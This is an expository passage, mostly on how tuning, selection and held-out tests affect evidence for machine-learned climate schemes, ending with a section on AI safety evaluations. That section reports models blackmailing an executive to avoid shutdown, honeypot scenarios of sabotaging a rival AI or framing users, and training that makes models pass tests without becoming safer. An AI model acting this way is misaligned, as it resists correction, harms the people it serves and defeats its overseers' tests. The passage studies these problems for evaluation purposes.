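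The years 1979–1999 don't provide an independent test either. Most of the target ranges came from satellite products and reanalyses covering at least 20 years between 1980 and 2020, so the tuning had already drawn on much of the same record. The 20-year simulations do show that the setting keeps working well beyond the length of the tuning runs, none of which lasted longer than a year.

Grundner's team also ran the tuned model for 20 years with the sea surface 4°C warmer everywhere and examined the last ten. Cloud tops rose, low cloud decreased in the tropics and middle latitudes, and total cloud cover fell by 1.65%. These changes added 0.53 watts per square metre of heating for each degree of warming. This is close to the IPCC's estimate of 0.42 for cloud feedback, although the two quantities are defined slightly differently.

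The warm run could have exposed a breakdown in the equation but didn't. However, nobody has observations of such a climate, and the main comparison was with expectations from other models and physical reasoning. The experiment also used only the new equation, so it gives no reason to think the equation responds to warming more accurately than the old scheme does.

### The equation's form and its learned numbers

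Retuning lowered the constant in the equation's first term from 0.444 to 0.118 and reduced ε by 42%. It also increased the main temperature coefficient by 83%, although the team describes the change in sensitivity to temperature as slight.

These changes have a large effect in a single box at −16°C (where the temperature terms drop out) and 90% humidity. If the box has 20 milligrams of cloud water per kilogram of air and humidity doesn't change with height, the equation gives a cloud fraction of 92% with the learned numbers and 66% with the retuned ones. The equation that performed well in ICON therefore differs somewhat from the one that symbolic regression found.

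The results mainly support the form of the equation, since they show that a formula combining these inputs in this way can match observed clouds better than the Sundqvist formula can. The evidence for the learned parameter values is weaker, because ICON performed poorly until tuning changed them. They may have been useful mostly as a starting point for the tuning.

The humidity-gradient term is a partial exception. Retuning changed its two parameters by only 0.3% and 7%, which the team sees as a sign that the term's role in marine stratocumulus is sound. That may be right, but the search started from the learned values, so it would also have barely changed them if the targets hardly depended on them. Paul and Proistosescu found that a good fit is often weak evidence about individual parameters.

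Tuning also changed parameters outside the equation. The assumed number of droplets in low clouds over the sea fell from 80 to 42 per cubic centimetre with the new equation, but stayed near 80 with the old scheme. Clouds with fewer droplets reflect less sunlight. The new equation makes more low cloud over the oceans, so the lower droplet number may have offset part of the extra reflection. If so, the simulated radiation depends partly on an adjustment that would not suit another model.

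Two more experiments could settle how much credit the learned numbers deserve. In the first, modellers would freeze the equation's ten numbers at their learned values and tune only the other 14 parameters. If the result were nearly as good as with full tuning, that would support the learned values. In the second, they would tune a different formula that also has ten free numbers. If it did equally well, the credit would belong to flexibility in general rather than to this equation.

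### Four combinations

Any claim that a new scheme improves a model can be checked with four runs: the old scheme and the new one, each with and without retuning. The error values in this table are invented.

| | Without retuning | With retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old scheme | 12 | 10 |
| New scheme | 15 | 9 |

If a team compares its retuned new scheme with the old model as it stood, it will find an improvement of 3, but retuning the old model alone would have achieved 2 of that. Swapping the schemes without retuning makes the new one worse by 3, which is an unfair comparison because the rest of the model was built around the old scheme. With both schemes retuned, the new one is better by 1. The left-hand column is still worth reporting because it shows how much the new scheme relies on the tuning.

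The top left-hand cell is hard to fill in practice because no working climate model is really untuned. ICON's default setting came from tuning an earlier version on a coarser grid. "Without retuning" can only mean that nobody has adjusted the model since its last change.

In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, Lamb (2026) shows how much the retuned baseline can matter. The paper studies how cloud droplets collide and merge into rain, using reference data from a detailed simulation that follows representative droplets through their collisions from 819 different starting conditions. Lamb tested four rain formulas published between 1969 and 2001 on 100 held-out simulations, first with their published coefficients and then with coefficients refitted to the training simulations. Refitting improved most of the formulas substantially, and the learned schemes'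 advantage over them often shrank or disappeared.

Lamb also had ten language models write new rain schemes and improve them over several rounds of automatic feedback. Of the 100 resulting schemes, 19 beat the best published formula on the held-out simulations, but only two beat that formula after it was refitted. So 17 of the 19 apparent successes depended on comparing a newly fitted scheme with coefficients from 2001, which other researchers had chosen for other data.

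The comparison may slightly underrate the learned schemes. Lamb had to rebuild two of them from their publications, and the rebuilt version of one did not reach the accuracy its developers had reported. All the tests also used a box model, which simulates one parcel of cloud without any surrounding atmosphere, so the ranking could change inside a climate model.

### A setting chosen by its match with rainfall

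In *Beyond the Training Data*, Heuer, Beucler and colleagues (2025) built a tuning option into a learned convection scheme for the climate model ICON. The scheme is a neural network that was trained on an American climate model, which runs a small storm simulation inside every grid column. The network also estimates its own error. ICON uses the network where the estimated error is below a lower threshold, its conventional convection scheme where the error is above an upper threshold, and a mix of the two in between. For instance, with thresholds at the 10th and 60th percentiles of estimated error, a column at the 35th percentile takes half its convection from each scheme.

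The team varied the thresholds and the weight given to conservation laws in training, and compared 181 candidates in one-year simulations. For closer study they picked the mixture with the smallest error in average rainfall at each latitude. They later ran a version of it for 20 years. The table shows the rainfall errors in millimetres a day.

| Convection scheme | One-year run | 20-year run |
|---|---|---|
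| Conventional | 0.491 | 0.382 |
| Network alone | 0.600 | 0.459 |
| Chosen mixture | 0.387 | 0.380 |

The mixture's lead over the conventional scheme fell from 0.104 to 0.002. On another measure, the contrast between tropical rainfall north and south of the equator, the mixture was almost perfect in the one-year run, but the conventional scheme came closer over 20 years.

One would expect a fall like this after choosing the best of many candidates on a single year of rain, because some of the winner's advantage is luck that does not carry over to other years. But selection may not be the only cause. The original networks made ICON unstable after one and a half to three years, so the team retrained them with random noise in their inputs before the long runs. The two columns therefore don't test exactly the same network. Heuer and colleagues warn that choices based on one-year runs cannot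 be expected to be robust, and they present the scheme as a proof of concept.

Modellers had tuned ICON to work with the conventional scheme, and nobody retuned it for the new schemes, which put them at a disadvantage. But the mixture also had an advantage, because it was the best of 181 attempts and the conventional scheme had only one.

The study also shows that offline skill can be a poor guide to performance in the climate model. Networks trained with low or moderate weight on conservation laws all had an offline R² of 0.88 to 0.90, while the one with the highest weight scored only 0.63. Selecting networks by offline score would have excluded it, yet a mixture that used it improved ICON's map of water vapour by a wide margin. Such gains often came with losses in other variables.

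### An equal test that the learned scheme lost

Sarauer and colleagues tuned ICON both with their microphysics network and with the conventional scheme, using the same algorithm and the same cloud and radiation targets. They ran the tuning from five random starting points for each version and kept the best result. They tuned to conditions in both January and July, and scored the remaining misfit so that zero means a perfect match.

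The two versions tied at 0.14 in January, but the network did worse in July, scoring 0.47 against the conventional scheme's 0.21. The totals were 0.61 and 0.35. The network had been trained on twelve days in and around late January, and the team suspects that it learned relationships peculiar to that season, but they can't be sure until they train it on July data as well. The tuning may also have slightly favoured the conventional scheme, because that scheme has two adjustable parameters that the network lacks and the team used it to set the allowed parameter ranges for both versions.

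The tuned values suggest that other schemes were compensating for errors in the network. With the network in place, tuning produced higher critical humidities in the cloud-cover scheme, which reduce cloud. Sarauer and colleagues think this partly offset the network version's excessive cloud without correcting the microphysics. Global cloud cover was still too high, at 68.5%, compared with 64.4% for the conventional scheme and an observed range of 61 to 66%.

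The team considers the network's lack of adjustable parameters an advantage, because it leaves fewer ways to hide errors. That is true of the network itself, but tuning the 15 parameters elsewhere in the model could still hide errors.

This negative result also strengthens the case for the cloud-cover equation, because a learned scheme can evidently fail the test of equal tuning even with a respectable offline score and ten years of stable simulation.

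### Training the whole model at once

Researchers fitted the schemes discussed so far offline, then tuned the climate model around them. NeuralGCM, a model from Google, combines these two steps. In *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) joined a conventional solver for large-scale air motion to a neural network that replaces all the usual parameterisations, including those for clouds, radiation and rain.

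The solver is written so that a computer can calculate how a small change in any of the network's parameters would alter a forecast hundreds of steps later. The network learns online, meaning that it is trained while running as part of the whole model. Each forecast starts from the state of the atmosphere in ERA5 and is compared with ERA5 at the later time, and the network is adjusted to reduce the difference. The forecasts lengthen from six hours to as much as five days as training proceeds.

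This is tuning on a very large scale. A conventional team adjusts a few dozen numbers to match a few global averages, whereas this training adjusts every number in a network to match whole maps of wind, temperature and moisture. Kochkov and colleagues also describe the model as "tuned to match ERA5". They take its realistic multi-year simulations as strong evidence for the disputed idea that learning to forecast weather is an effective way to tune parameterisations for climate. They add that learning from forecasts will probably not be enough for processes such as cloud feedback, which hardly affect the weather over a few days.

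The four-way comparison no longer works for such a model, because there is no version of the network from before the tuning. It is also hard to say what the network has learned about clouds. It could compensate for errors in the solver and for the coarse grid, and its output combines the effects of all the small-scale processes, so this version of the model can't separate rain from evaporation.

Researchers could still, in principle, make a fair comparison by attaching a conventional set of cloud and radiation schemes to the same solver and fitting their parameters to the same ERA5 forecasts. If the neural network then did better, its advantage would not be due to the training method alone. Kochkov and colleagues instead compared NeuralGCM with existing models. Over 2020, NeuralGCM's error in the map of water vapour was 1.09 mm, against 1.74 mm for X-SHiELD, a much finer model that simulates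 large storms directly. Kochkov and colleagues acknowledge that using ERA5 as the standard slightly favours NeuralGCM, but point out that ERA5's errors are small compared with those of the models.

Some selection also happened outside training. The team used coarse versions of NeuralGCM for climate simulations partly because these took little enough computing that the team could search for stable versions. Of 37 simulations with the chosen version, 22 ran for the full 40 years, and the published climate results come from those 22.

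End-to-end training can also turn almost any observation into a target. *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations* (2024) trains NeuralGCM directly on satellite measurements of rainfall, which is difficult to get right in both climate models and reanalyses. This is a sensible way to improve the simulated rainfall, but once the model has trained on a satellite record, matching that record is mainly evidence that the training worked. Evidence about the learned physics has to come from data not used in training, such as later years, or from conditions unlike the training period, such as a much warmer ocean.

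## Testing learned climate models on held-out years and other climates

A neural network that matches recent decades may have learned how the atmosphere responds to warmer seas and more carbon dioxide, or only which conditions happened to occur together in those decades. Researchers can test this by running it under conditions absent from its training data, such as the years after the training period, an ocean several degrees warmer than today's, or a climate from thousands of years ago. They can also train a network to imitate another climate model, then run that model under any conditions they choose to get the correct output for comparison.

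Tests under conditions further from the record reveal more, but the right answer is harder to know. ERA5 describes the weather of 2020 closely, fossils and sediments give a rougher picture of the last ice age, and nobody has measured the atmosphere above an ocean 4°C warmer than today's. Training a learned model to imitate another climate model avoids this problem, because the other model's output is the right answer by definition. However, the test then measures agreement with that model rather than with the Earth.

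### The ten years after training

In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI models of the atmosphere from six groups under common rules. The groups could train only on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014, and the models were tested on 2015–2024. The groups ran each model five times from late 1978 to the end of 2024, using observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice. Henn and colleagues compared these runs with one from a conventional model, the atmospheric part of GFDL's CM4.

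The eight models work in very different ways. Two are versions of NeuralGCM, which keeps a conventional solver for large-scale air motion. ACE2.1-ERA5, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a neural network to step the whole atmosphere forward six hours at a time. ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen and DLESyM also step forward with neural networks, as does MD-1.5, which steps a month at a time. NVIDIA's cBottle instead uses the sea surface temperatures to generate a separate snapshot of the weather for each moment.

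When Henn and colleagues compared the AI models and CM4 with ERA5, most of the AI models had smaller average errors than CM4. This comparison favours the AI models because they trained on ERA5, whereas CM4's developers did not tune directly to it. The CM4 run ends in 2014, so the comparison covers only years that the AI models had trained on and mainly shows that the training worked. In the test years, the AI models' errors were generally larger, and most of the models were too cold.

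The models differed more in how well they captured the extra warmth of 2015–2024. NeuralGCM, DLESyM and the two ArchesWeather models came closer to ERA5 than ACE2.1, MD-1.5 and cBottle did. ACE2.1 and MD-1.5 had already reproduced the warming in the training years poorly. cBottle had done better there, so its weakness became clear only in the held-out years.

This is a fairly easy test because, as in any AMIP run, the observed ocean temperatures already supply much of the warming. The models only have to simulate how the air, land and ice respond. Ten years is also too short to measure a trend precisely.

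The test years were not completely new either. The DLESyM team submitted an existing version trained on data up to June 2016, which included 18 months of the test decade. The other developers could have known the test years too, because researchers proposed AIMIP in late 2024, when almost all of the decade's weather was on record. The original ACE2 had been trained on data up to 2022. Retraining a network on earlier years removes the later data's influence on its parameters, but those data can still affect the model through design choices its developers made while working with them.

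Other learned models also lag behind the changing climate. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, examined northern winter temperatures over land in years outside the training data. They tested two weather models, FourCastNet and Pangu-Weather, on 2020–2025, and the original ACE2 on 1996–2010. All three predicted temperatures that were too cold on average and resembled those of 15 to 20 years earlier. Over the eastern United States, ACE2 lagged by about 30 years. A forecast that repeats the weather of nine days before has no such lag.

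FourCastNet was 0.9°C too cold in the hottest tenth of its forecasts but had almost no error in the coldest tenth. Landsberg and Barnes suggest that its training data contained too few examples of modern heat. ACE2's errors were largest in the regions and seasons that had warmed most. It was tested on years between its two blocks of training data, 1940–1995 and most of 2011–2022, so it had trained on even warmer years than the ones it got wrong. Both patterns are consistent with predictions being pulled towards the average climate of the training data.

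### Carbon dioxide as a clock

Henn and colleagues left carbon dioxide out of the models' inputs, although it is the main cause of recent warming. Its concentration rises every year, so each value almost identifies the year. In 1997, for example, it was about 363 parts per million, and one of the strongest El Niños on record began. An El Niño is a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific that changes weather around the world. A large network could learn to produce El Niño weather whenever the input is close to 363, without learning how the ocean causes it. It would do very well on the training years, but this would not help it in 2020, when the concentration was higher than in any training year. Its score on the training years would partly reflect recognition of the year, much as a language model's safety score may partly reflect recognition of the test.

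A network can also confuse the effects of two inputs that rise together. In an invented example, the air warms by 1.2°C for every degree of ocean warming, and carbon dioxide has no separate effect. In the training data, each degree of ocean warming comes with an extra 100 parts per million of carbon dioxide. A network that attributes 0.3°C of the air's warming to the ocean and 0.9°C to the carbon dioxide fits these data perfectly. If researchers warm the ocean by 4°C and hold carbon dioxide constant, the network predicts 1.2°C of warming instead of 4.8°C. Testing on later years would not reveal the error, because ocean temperature and carbon dioxide keep rising together.

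Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) found that the original version of ACE2, which used carbon dioxide as an input, accurately reproduced global temperature trends over 80 years. But its responses were not entirely realistic when they changed carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature separately. ACE2.1, which lacks the carbon dioxide input, could not capture the warming trend, and Henn and colleagues think the missing input is the likely reason. If so, the original version's match with past warming depended partly on a shortcut from carbon dioxide to temperature.

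Excluding carbon dioxide solves only part of the problem. The ocean has warmed as greenhouse gases have increased, so a network can still attribute the gases' direct effects to the warmer ocean.

### An ocean 2 or 4°C warmer

The groups in AIMIP also repeated their simulations with the sea surface uniformly warmer, by 2°C in one set of runs and 4°C in another. According to conventional models and physical theory, the air over the ocean should warm about as much as the water, and land should warm more. The table compares the results with the models' performance in 2015–2024. Its last column gives a technical detail that may have affected the warmer runs.

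| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Land in the warmer runs | Sea temperatures supplied over land |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM | Closer to ERA5 | Warms more than the ocean | None needed |
| DLESyM | Closer to ERA5 | Warms more than the ocean | Interpolated from the ocean, and warmed |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Closer to ERA5 | Warms, but without the extra warming | Fixed averages, not warmed |
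| ACE2.1 | Too weak | Cools | None needed |
| cBottle | Too weak | Cools | Fixed at 17°C, not warmed |
| MD-1.5 | Too weak | Cools | Fixed average, not warmed |

ACE2.1, cBottle and MD-1.5 also warmed the air over the ocean too little. The models also differed in rainfall, though most produced more rain in the tropical belts where moist air converges and rises, as CM4 does.

The last column matters because many networks need a sea surface temperature in every grid box, even over land, where there is none. Four of the models filled the land boxes with values that stayed the same when the ocean warmed, so they received a contrast between sea and land that did not exist in their training data. This may have made the test unfair to them. But the fill values can't explain the whole pattern, because ACE2.1 needed none and its land cooled, while the ArchesWeather models had fill values that did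 not warm and their land warmed.

There are no observations of such a world, so Henn and colleagues used CM4, a conventional climate model, as their reference, and only for the 4°C runs. One conventional model cannot show exactly how much the land should warm, because such models disagree and may share errors. But a model whose land cools when the ocean is 4°C warmer is almost certainly wrong, whichever model serves as the reference. The test is therefore better at ruling models out than at confirming them.

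The models that did better on recent warming are also the ones whose land warmed. Counting each group once, three groups did well on both tests and three did badly on both. If the two tests were unrelated, a perfect match would occur by chance one time in 20. This is modest evidence from six groups, and the pattern was not predicted in advance. But it makes sense, because a model that responds too weakly to a slightly warmer ocean will probably respond badly to a much warmer one. Doing well on the easier test was not enough for the ArchesWeather models, which captured recent warming but missed the extra warming over land.

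NeuralGCM did well on temperatures near the surface but worse higher up. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) reports that the model fails to reproduce the expected warming around the boundary between the lower atmosphere and the stratosphere, and warms the upper air near the poles too much. As a result, it only partly reproduces the strengthening and poleward shift of the jet streams in conventional models. Its results were much closer to those of conventional models with 2°C of warming than with 4°C, so a good result for a moderately warmer ocean is weak evidence that the model will do well for a much warmer one. As with the hybrid ICON model's 4°C run, these comparisons are with expectations, not measurements.

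### Warming the ocean one patch at a time

Warming the whole ocean shows only the combined effect of many regions, and errors in different regions may cancel. Van Loon, Rugenstein and Barnes (2025), in *Reanalysis-based Global Radiative Response to Sea Surface Temperature Patterns*, therefore divided the ocean into 109 overlapping patches. Using the original ACE2, they warmed and cooled each patch by up to 2°C and measured the change in the planet's energy balance. This required 2,616 simulated years, which take a few days to run with ACE2 and usually weeks with a conventional model.

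In these experiments carbon dioxide stays fixed, so the forcing F is zero and any change in the energy balance is the radiative response R. Van Loon and colleagues turned the results into a map of sensitivities. To estimate the response to any pattern of ocean temperatures, they added up the contributions:

R ≈ Σⱼ aⱼ gⱼ Tⱼ

Here Tⱼ is the temperature change in ocean box j, gⱼ is the sensitivity there, and aⱼ is the box's share of the ice-free ocean.

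ACE2's map looked physically sensible and broadly resembled the average of five conventional models. Warming the western tropical Pacific increased the planet's loss of energy, because the warmth spread through the upper atmosphere and favoured low clouds further east, which reflect sunlight. Warming the eastern Pacific had the opposite effect, because it reduced low clouds there.

But when Van Loon and colleagues combined the map with the historical record of ocean temperatures, it did not predict the expected decline in R. R should become more negative as the planet warms, because a warmer planet should lose more energy. The training data may be part of the problem, because ERA5 itself does not have the correct trend in the energy balance. ACE2 also lacks a rule that conserves energy. The method is also limited because its result depends on the size of the disturbance. Using only patches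 warmed by 4°C gave a more realistic history.

By contrast, an older version of ACE, trained on a weather model's output, had a noisy map with the wrong sign in important regions, including the subtropical eastern Pacific. Its reconstruction of the historical response was still comparable to those of conventional models, so someone who checked only the historical total would have preferred the version with the worse map. Van Loon and colleagues suspect that errors in the map cancelled in the total, as the errors in CM3 did.

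### The last ice age

About 20,000 years ago, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe, and the air contained much less carbon dioxide than today. Scientists estimate temperatures then from proxies, such as the chemistry of shells in ocean sediments. A model that responds too strongly to rising carbon dioxide will probably also cool too much when carbon dioxide is low. Unlike the warm-ocean runs, a simulation of this period can be compared with a reference that comes largely from the real Earth.

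The value of testing on another climate is clearest in a conventional model, CESM2 (version 2 of the US Community Earth System Model). CESM2 simulates the modern climate well, but its climate sensitivity is above 5°C, far outside the IPCC's likely range. *Constraining the climate sensitivity in CESM2* compares its simulation of the ice age with proxy data and with two earlier versions of the model. The earlier versions cooled by about the right amount, but CESM2 cooled by more than 11°C, which is outside the proxy data's uncertainty range. The main reason was a strong cloud feedback, in which clouds reflected more sunlight as the planet cooled.

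To find the component responsible, *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2* (2022) replaced the new cloud schemes with older ones, one at a time, and repeated the ice-age simulation. ("LGM" stands for Last Glacial Maximum, the coldest part of the ice age.) It traced the excessive cooling to the new schemes for cloud microphysics and ice-crystal formation, a fault that the model's good match with modern observations had not exposed.

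The ice age is still an imperfect guide to the future. Proxies are sparse and have errors, and scientists often use climate models to help fill the gaps. Huge ice sheets also affected the climate then, and clouds may respond differently to warming than to cooling. A large mismatch with the ice age is a reason to doubt a model, but a good match is weaker evidence that the model will be right about a warmer world.

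### Simulated worlds with known answers

In a perfect-model test, researchers treat one climate model as if it were the Earth. They train a network on some of the model's simulations and check the network's output against others. These simulations have no measurement error, and researchers can run the climate model under conditions that will never occur in nature.

*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) used this method to investigate why versions of ACE2 fail when carbon dioxide and ocean temperature change separately. The reference was SHiELD, a conventional atmospheric model from GFDL. One network, ACE2-SHiELD, was trained on SHiELD simulations of the historical period and reproduced them accurately. But when it was given the observed ocean temperatures with carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level, it simulated only about 0.3°C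 of warming between 1980 and 2020, which is far too little. In training, it had learned to link too much of the warming to carbon dioxide instead of ocean temperature.

Another network, ACE2-SOM, had passed harder tests. It had trained on stable climates with one, two and four times the 1997 level of carbon dioxide, together with a simple ocean that could warm and cool. It then correctly simulated an unseen climate with three times that level, and one in which carbon dioxide rose 2% a year. In all these cases, high carbon dioxide came with a correspondingly warm ocean.

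When the team suddenly quadrupled carbon dioxide, the ocean correctly stayed cool at first. SHiELD's lower atmosphere warmed slowly, but ACE2-SOM's reached its final, much warmer state within about 90 days. Rainfall in ACE2-SOM also fell by almost 1 mm a day, roughly ten times the drop in SHiELD. Most of that drop came from a built-in rule that balances the water budget, which reduced the rain because the air was gaining vapour much too quickly.

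Clark and colleagues corrected this with new training data. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, with an ocean that warmed by 1°C a year. Every 30 days they changed the carbon dioxide level at random, to between a quarter of its 1997 value and 16 times that value. They trained a new network on a mixture of these runs, historical runs and stable climates. The network needed only 90 simulated years of training data, compared with about 132 for ACE2-SHiELD and 120 for ACE2-SOM.

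The new network matched SHiELD closely after the sudden quadrupling. With the ocean 4°C warmer, the typical error in its map of the temperature response was 0.22°C. To check the cause, the team trained the same design on an equal number of years without the random carbon dioxide runs. That version did reasonably well when carbon dioxide stayed at its 1979 level but much worse in the more extreme tests. The improvement therefore came mainly from the new data, although the better design helped a little.

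This experiment identifies the cause of an error far more clearly than any comparison with the historical record can. But as Beucler and colleagues point out, such a test can show only that a network matches its reference model. Long runs can also reveal faults that do not appear in short ones. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the new network suddenly changed behaviour in year 506, and the air near the surface warmed by 1.6°C in about eight years.

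### An ocean network in the mid-Holocene

Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, combined a past climate with a perfect-model test. They trained neural networks to imitate the ocean in CESM2's simulation of the pre-industrial climate. They then gave the networks the winds, heat and sunlight from CESM2's simulation of the mid-Holocene, 6,000 years ago, when Earth's slightly different orbit changed the seasons. They judged the networks against CESM2's own mid-Holocene ocean, so CESM2's errors about the real past did not affect the test.

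They chose the mid-Holocene because it is new without being extreme. In any region, at most 0.01% of its temperatures and salinities lay outside the range of the training simulation, compared with up to 0.7% in a run with rising carbon dioxide. If a network fails in the mid-Holocene, it can't be because the water was hotter than any in its training data.

In the upper Pacific, the network's pattern of change in the seasons had a correlation of 0.87 with CESM2's but was only about two thirds as strong. The network did worse on long-term changes. In the version the paper describes in most detail, the correlation was 0.44 across the upper Pacific and close to zero in the Atlantic, and the network missed the slow cooling of deeper water.

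Subel and Zanna also tested two simpler methods that estimate the ocean's state from surface conditions, without using its earlier state. For the seasonal change in the Pacific, these reached correlations of only 0.13 and 0.27, so the full network must have learned something about how the ocean evolves. But for the long-term change in the tropical Pacific, one of them reached 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the full network. A high correlation there is weak evidence that a network has learned ocean dynamics, because a method without any dynamics can also reach one.

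Their most important result for model selection is that checkpoints with similar errors on held-out data from the training climate varied widely in skill in the mid-Holocene. Checkpoints are versions of a network saved during training, and developers commonly keep the one with the lowest held-out error. Subel and Zanna compared many checkpoints from four training runs, and most had errors between 0.18 and 0.36°C. In the Pacific, checkpoints with larger errors tended to respond better, though the link was very weak in some runs. In the Atlantic, the direction of the link differed between runs, and Subel and Zanna warn against drawing strong conclusions from it.

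With longer training, the networks trained on the pre-industrial climate had lower error on familiar conditions but responded worse to new ones. After about 50 passes through the data, their average correlation in the Pacific fell to 0.21 in one run and 0.12 in the other. Choosing a network by its error on familiar conditions could therefore mean choosing one that responds badly to a change in climate.

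### After a test has guided a revision

Subel and Zanna found this decline in the mid-Holocene results, then reported checkpoints from before it began. They disclose this, and they did not pick the best of the early checkpoints, since the Pacific correlation of 0.44 is at the bottom of the range for that group. But they had used the mid-Holocene results to help select the networks, so the mid-Holocene was no longer a fully independent test of them.

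The same thing happened to CESM2 on a larger scale. *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2* identifies two changes to the cloud microphysics: removing an inappropriate limit on the number of ice crystals, and calculating it in shorter time steps. The revised model with these changes, PaleoCalibr, has a sensitivity of about 4°C. Because the researchers developed it to respond realistically to ice-age conditions, its agreement with the ice age is now a result of tuning, like the Hamburg model's match with past warming.

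The revision still has some support apart from the ice age data, because an arbitrary limit on ice crystals is questionable physics and shorter time steps normally make a calculation more accurate. These reasons would be weaker if the researchers had tried many changes and kept the ones that reduced the cooling. Researchers could now test the revised model on other past climates, especially warm ones, provided that nobody used those climates to choose the changes.

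Repeated attempts weaken a test. In the earlier example, where sound models pass a new test 80% of the time and the others 20%, a pass raised the probability that a model was sound from 50% to 80%. Suppose instead that modellers may adjust a failing model and try again, up to five attempts in all, and each attempt has the same chance of success as the first. Nearly all the sound models eventually pass, but so do 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the others. A pass then raises the probability to only 60%, so anyone who hears about the pass but not the number of attempts will be too confident.

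Training on the conditions used in a test changes what the test shows even more. In response to the failures of ACE2-SHiELD and ACE2-SOM, Clark and colleagues created training runs in which the ocean warms by up to 5°C while carbon dioxide varies independently, so a 4°C warming is now within the range of the training data. The new network's success in the 4°C test shows that it can imitate SHiELD at that level of warming, which was the aim, but not that it can extrapolate to conditions outside its training data.

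AIMIP's warm-ocean runs could lose their value as a test in the same way, since every group now knows that the land in its model should warm. A developer could correct the land temperatures directly without fixing the errors higher in the atmosphere. In a perfect-model test, at least, it is easy to create a new test. Once the developers have frozen their network, someone else can run the reference model with a new pattern of ocean warming and compare its results with the network's.

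## Safety evaluations that become training targets

Clark and colleagues added much warmer oceans to their network's training data, so its success in the 4°C test no longer showed that it could extrapolate. AI developers can weaken the evidence from a safety evaluation in the same way. When a model misbehaves in a test, its developer usually tries to fix the fault, often by training the model on similar situations. A better score afterwards may mean that the model is safer in general, or only that it has learned to behave well in that kind of test.

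### How a test reaches the model

A safety evaluation becomes a training target most directly when developers train a model on prompts that resemble the test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses some evaluations called honeypots, scenarios that deliberately give a model an opportunity for serious wrongdoing. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic writes that it trained the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 on honeypot-like prompts but did not train Opus 4.5 on any.

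A developer can also respond to a failed evaluation by writing new training data that doesn't imitate the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes this as standard practice at Anthropic. Staff look for the cause of a bad result, test fixes in small experiments, and use the successful ones in a full training run. The evaluation then influences the model through the people who read the results, much as Held suspects the temperature record influences climate models.

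Selection by score is only partly documented. Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their training data by the honeypot scores of the resulting models. It is less clear whether developers choose among checkpoints this way. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the company tested the model throughout fine-tuning, so its staff knew how intermediate versions scored. They may have used those scores to decide which version to release, but that is an inference.

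Test items can also leak into the training data by accident. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, reports a severe case. Before reporting any results, the developers compared six public benchmarks with their training data and found that it already contained the test prompts of PL-Guard, which would otherwise have been the ideal benchmark for their classifier. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes smaller leaks in a model that screens prompts for attacks. The model's training data overlapped with 21.3% of the test prompts in one safety benchmark, Aegis-2.0, and 10.0% of the attacks in another, S-Eval. Such figures depend on how loosely the check matches texts. An earlier rule in the same project was so loose that it removed over 90% of the candidate rows.

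Other leaks are inferred. *Gate AI* (2026) says modern language models have almost certainly seen the public test sets for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), but gives no measurement.

Filtering doesn't fully solve the problem. Anthropic filtered Opus 4.5's training data to remove documents that matched known test questions, but rephrased questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition, got through. On one of them, the model's working led to 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237. AIME tests ability rather than safety, but a rephrased safety prompt could get past the same filters.

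### The blackmail scenarios

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of agentic misalignment, its term for when a model working as an agent (using tools to carry out tasks with little supervision) harms the people it works for. In one scenario, the model handles email for a fictional organisation and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the decision or threaten to expose the affair unless Kyle cancels the shutdown. Models from several developers often chose blackmail.

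Anthropic later added two more kinds of honeypot, one in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research and another in which it can frame a user for serious crimes.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake, training for other abilities might have caused it as a side effect, or the safety training might have left a gap. They now think the gap was mostly responsible. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data consisted of ordinary chats without tools. In situations these data didn't cover, the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from the internet and fiction, where an AI facing shutdown often behaves badly. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often in the research-sabotage scenario when the AI in the story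 had a name other than Claude.

### Training on near copies of the test

The team first tried training against the evaluation. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on examples in which the AI resists the temptation. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across the three kinds of honeypot. A token is a word or piece of a word.

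| Training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, AI resists | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, AI resists and explains its values | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first attempt used about 10,000 examples, each showing the right action in a very similar situation, but it reduced misbehaviour surprisingly little. In many of the examples, the AI had ignored the opportunity to misbehave. The team then had the model write new responses with extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect established rules, and deleted the instructions before training. The new responses more often discussed why the unethical option was wrong, and training on them reduced misbehaviour to about 3%.

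Kutasov and colleagues then checked the models with automated audits, in which one AI model plays the users and tools in a wide range of simulated situations and another scores how the tested model behaves. Training on near copies of the honeypots had cut the honeypot score almost to zero but had not reduced misbehaviour in the audits, so the score no longer indicated how the models would behave elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it.

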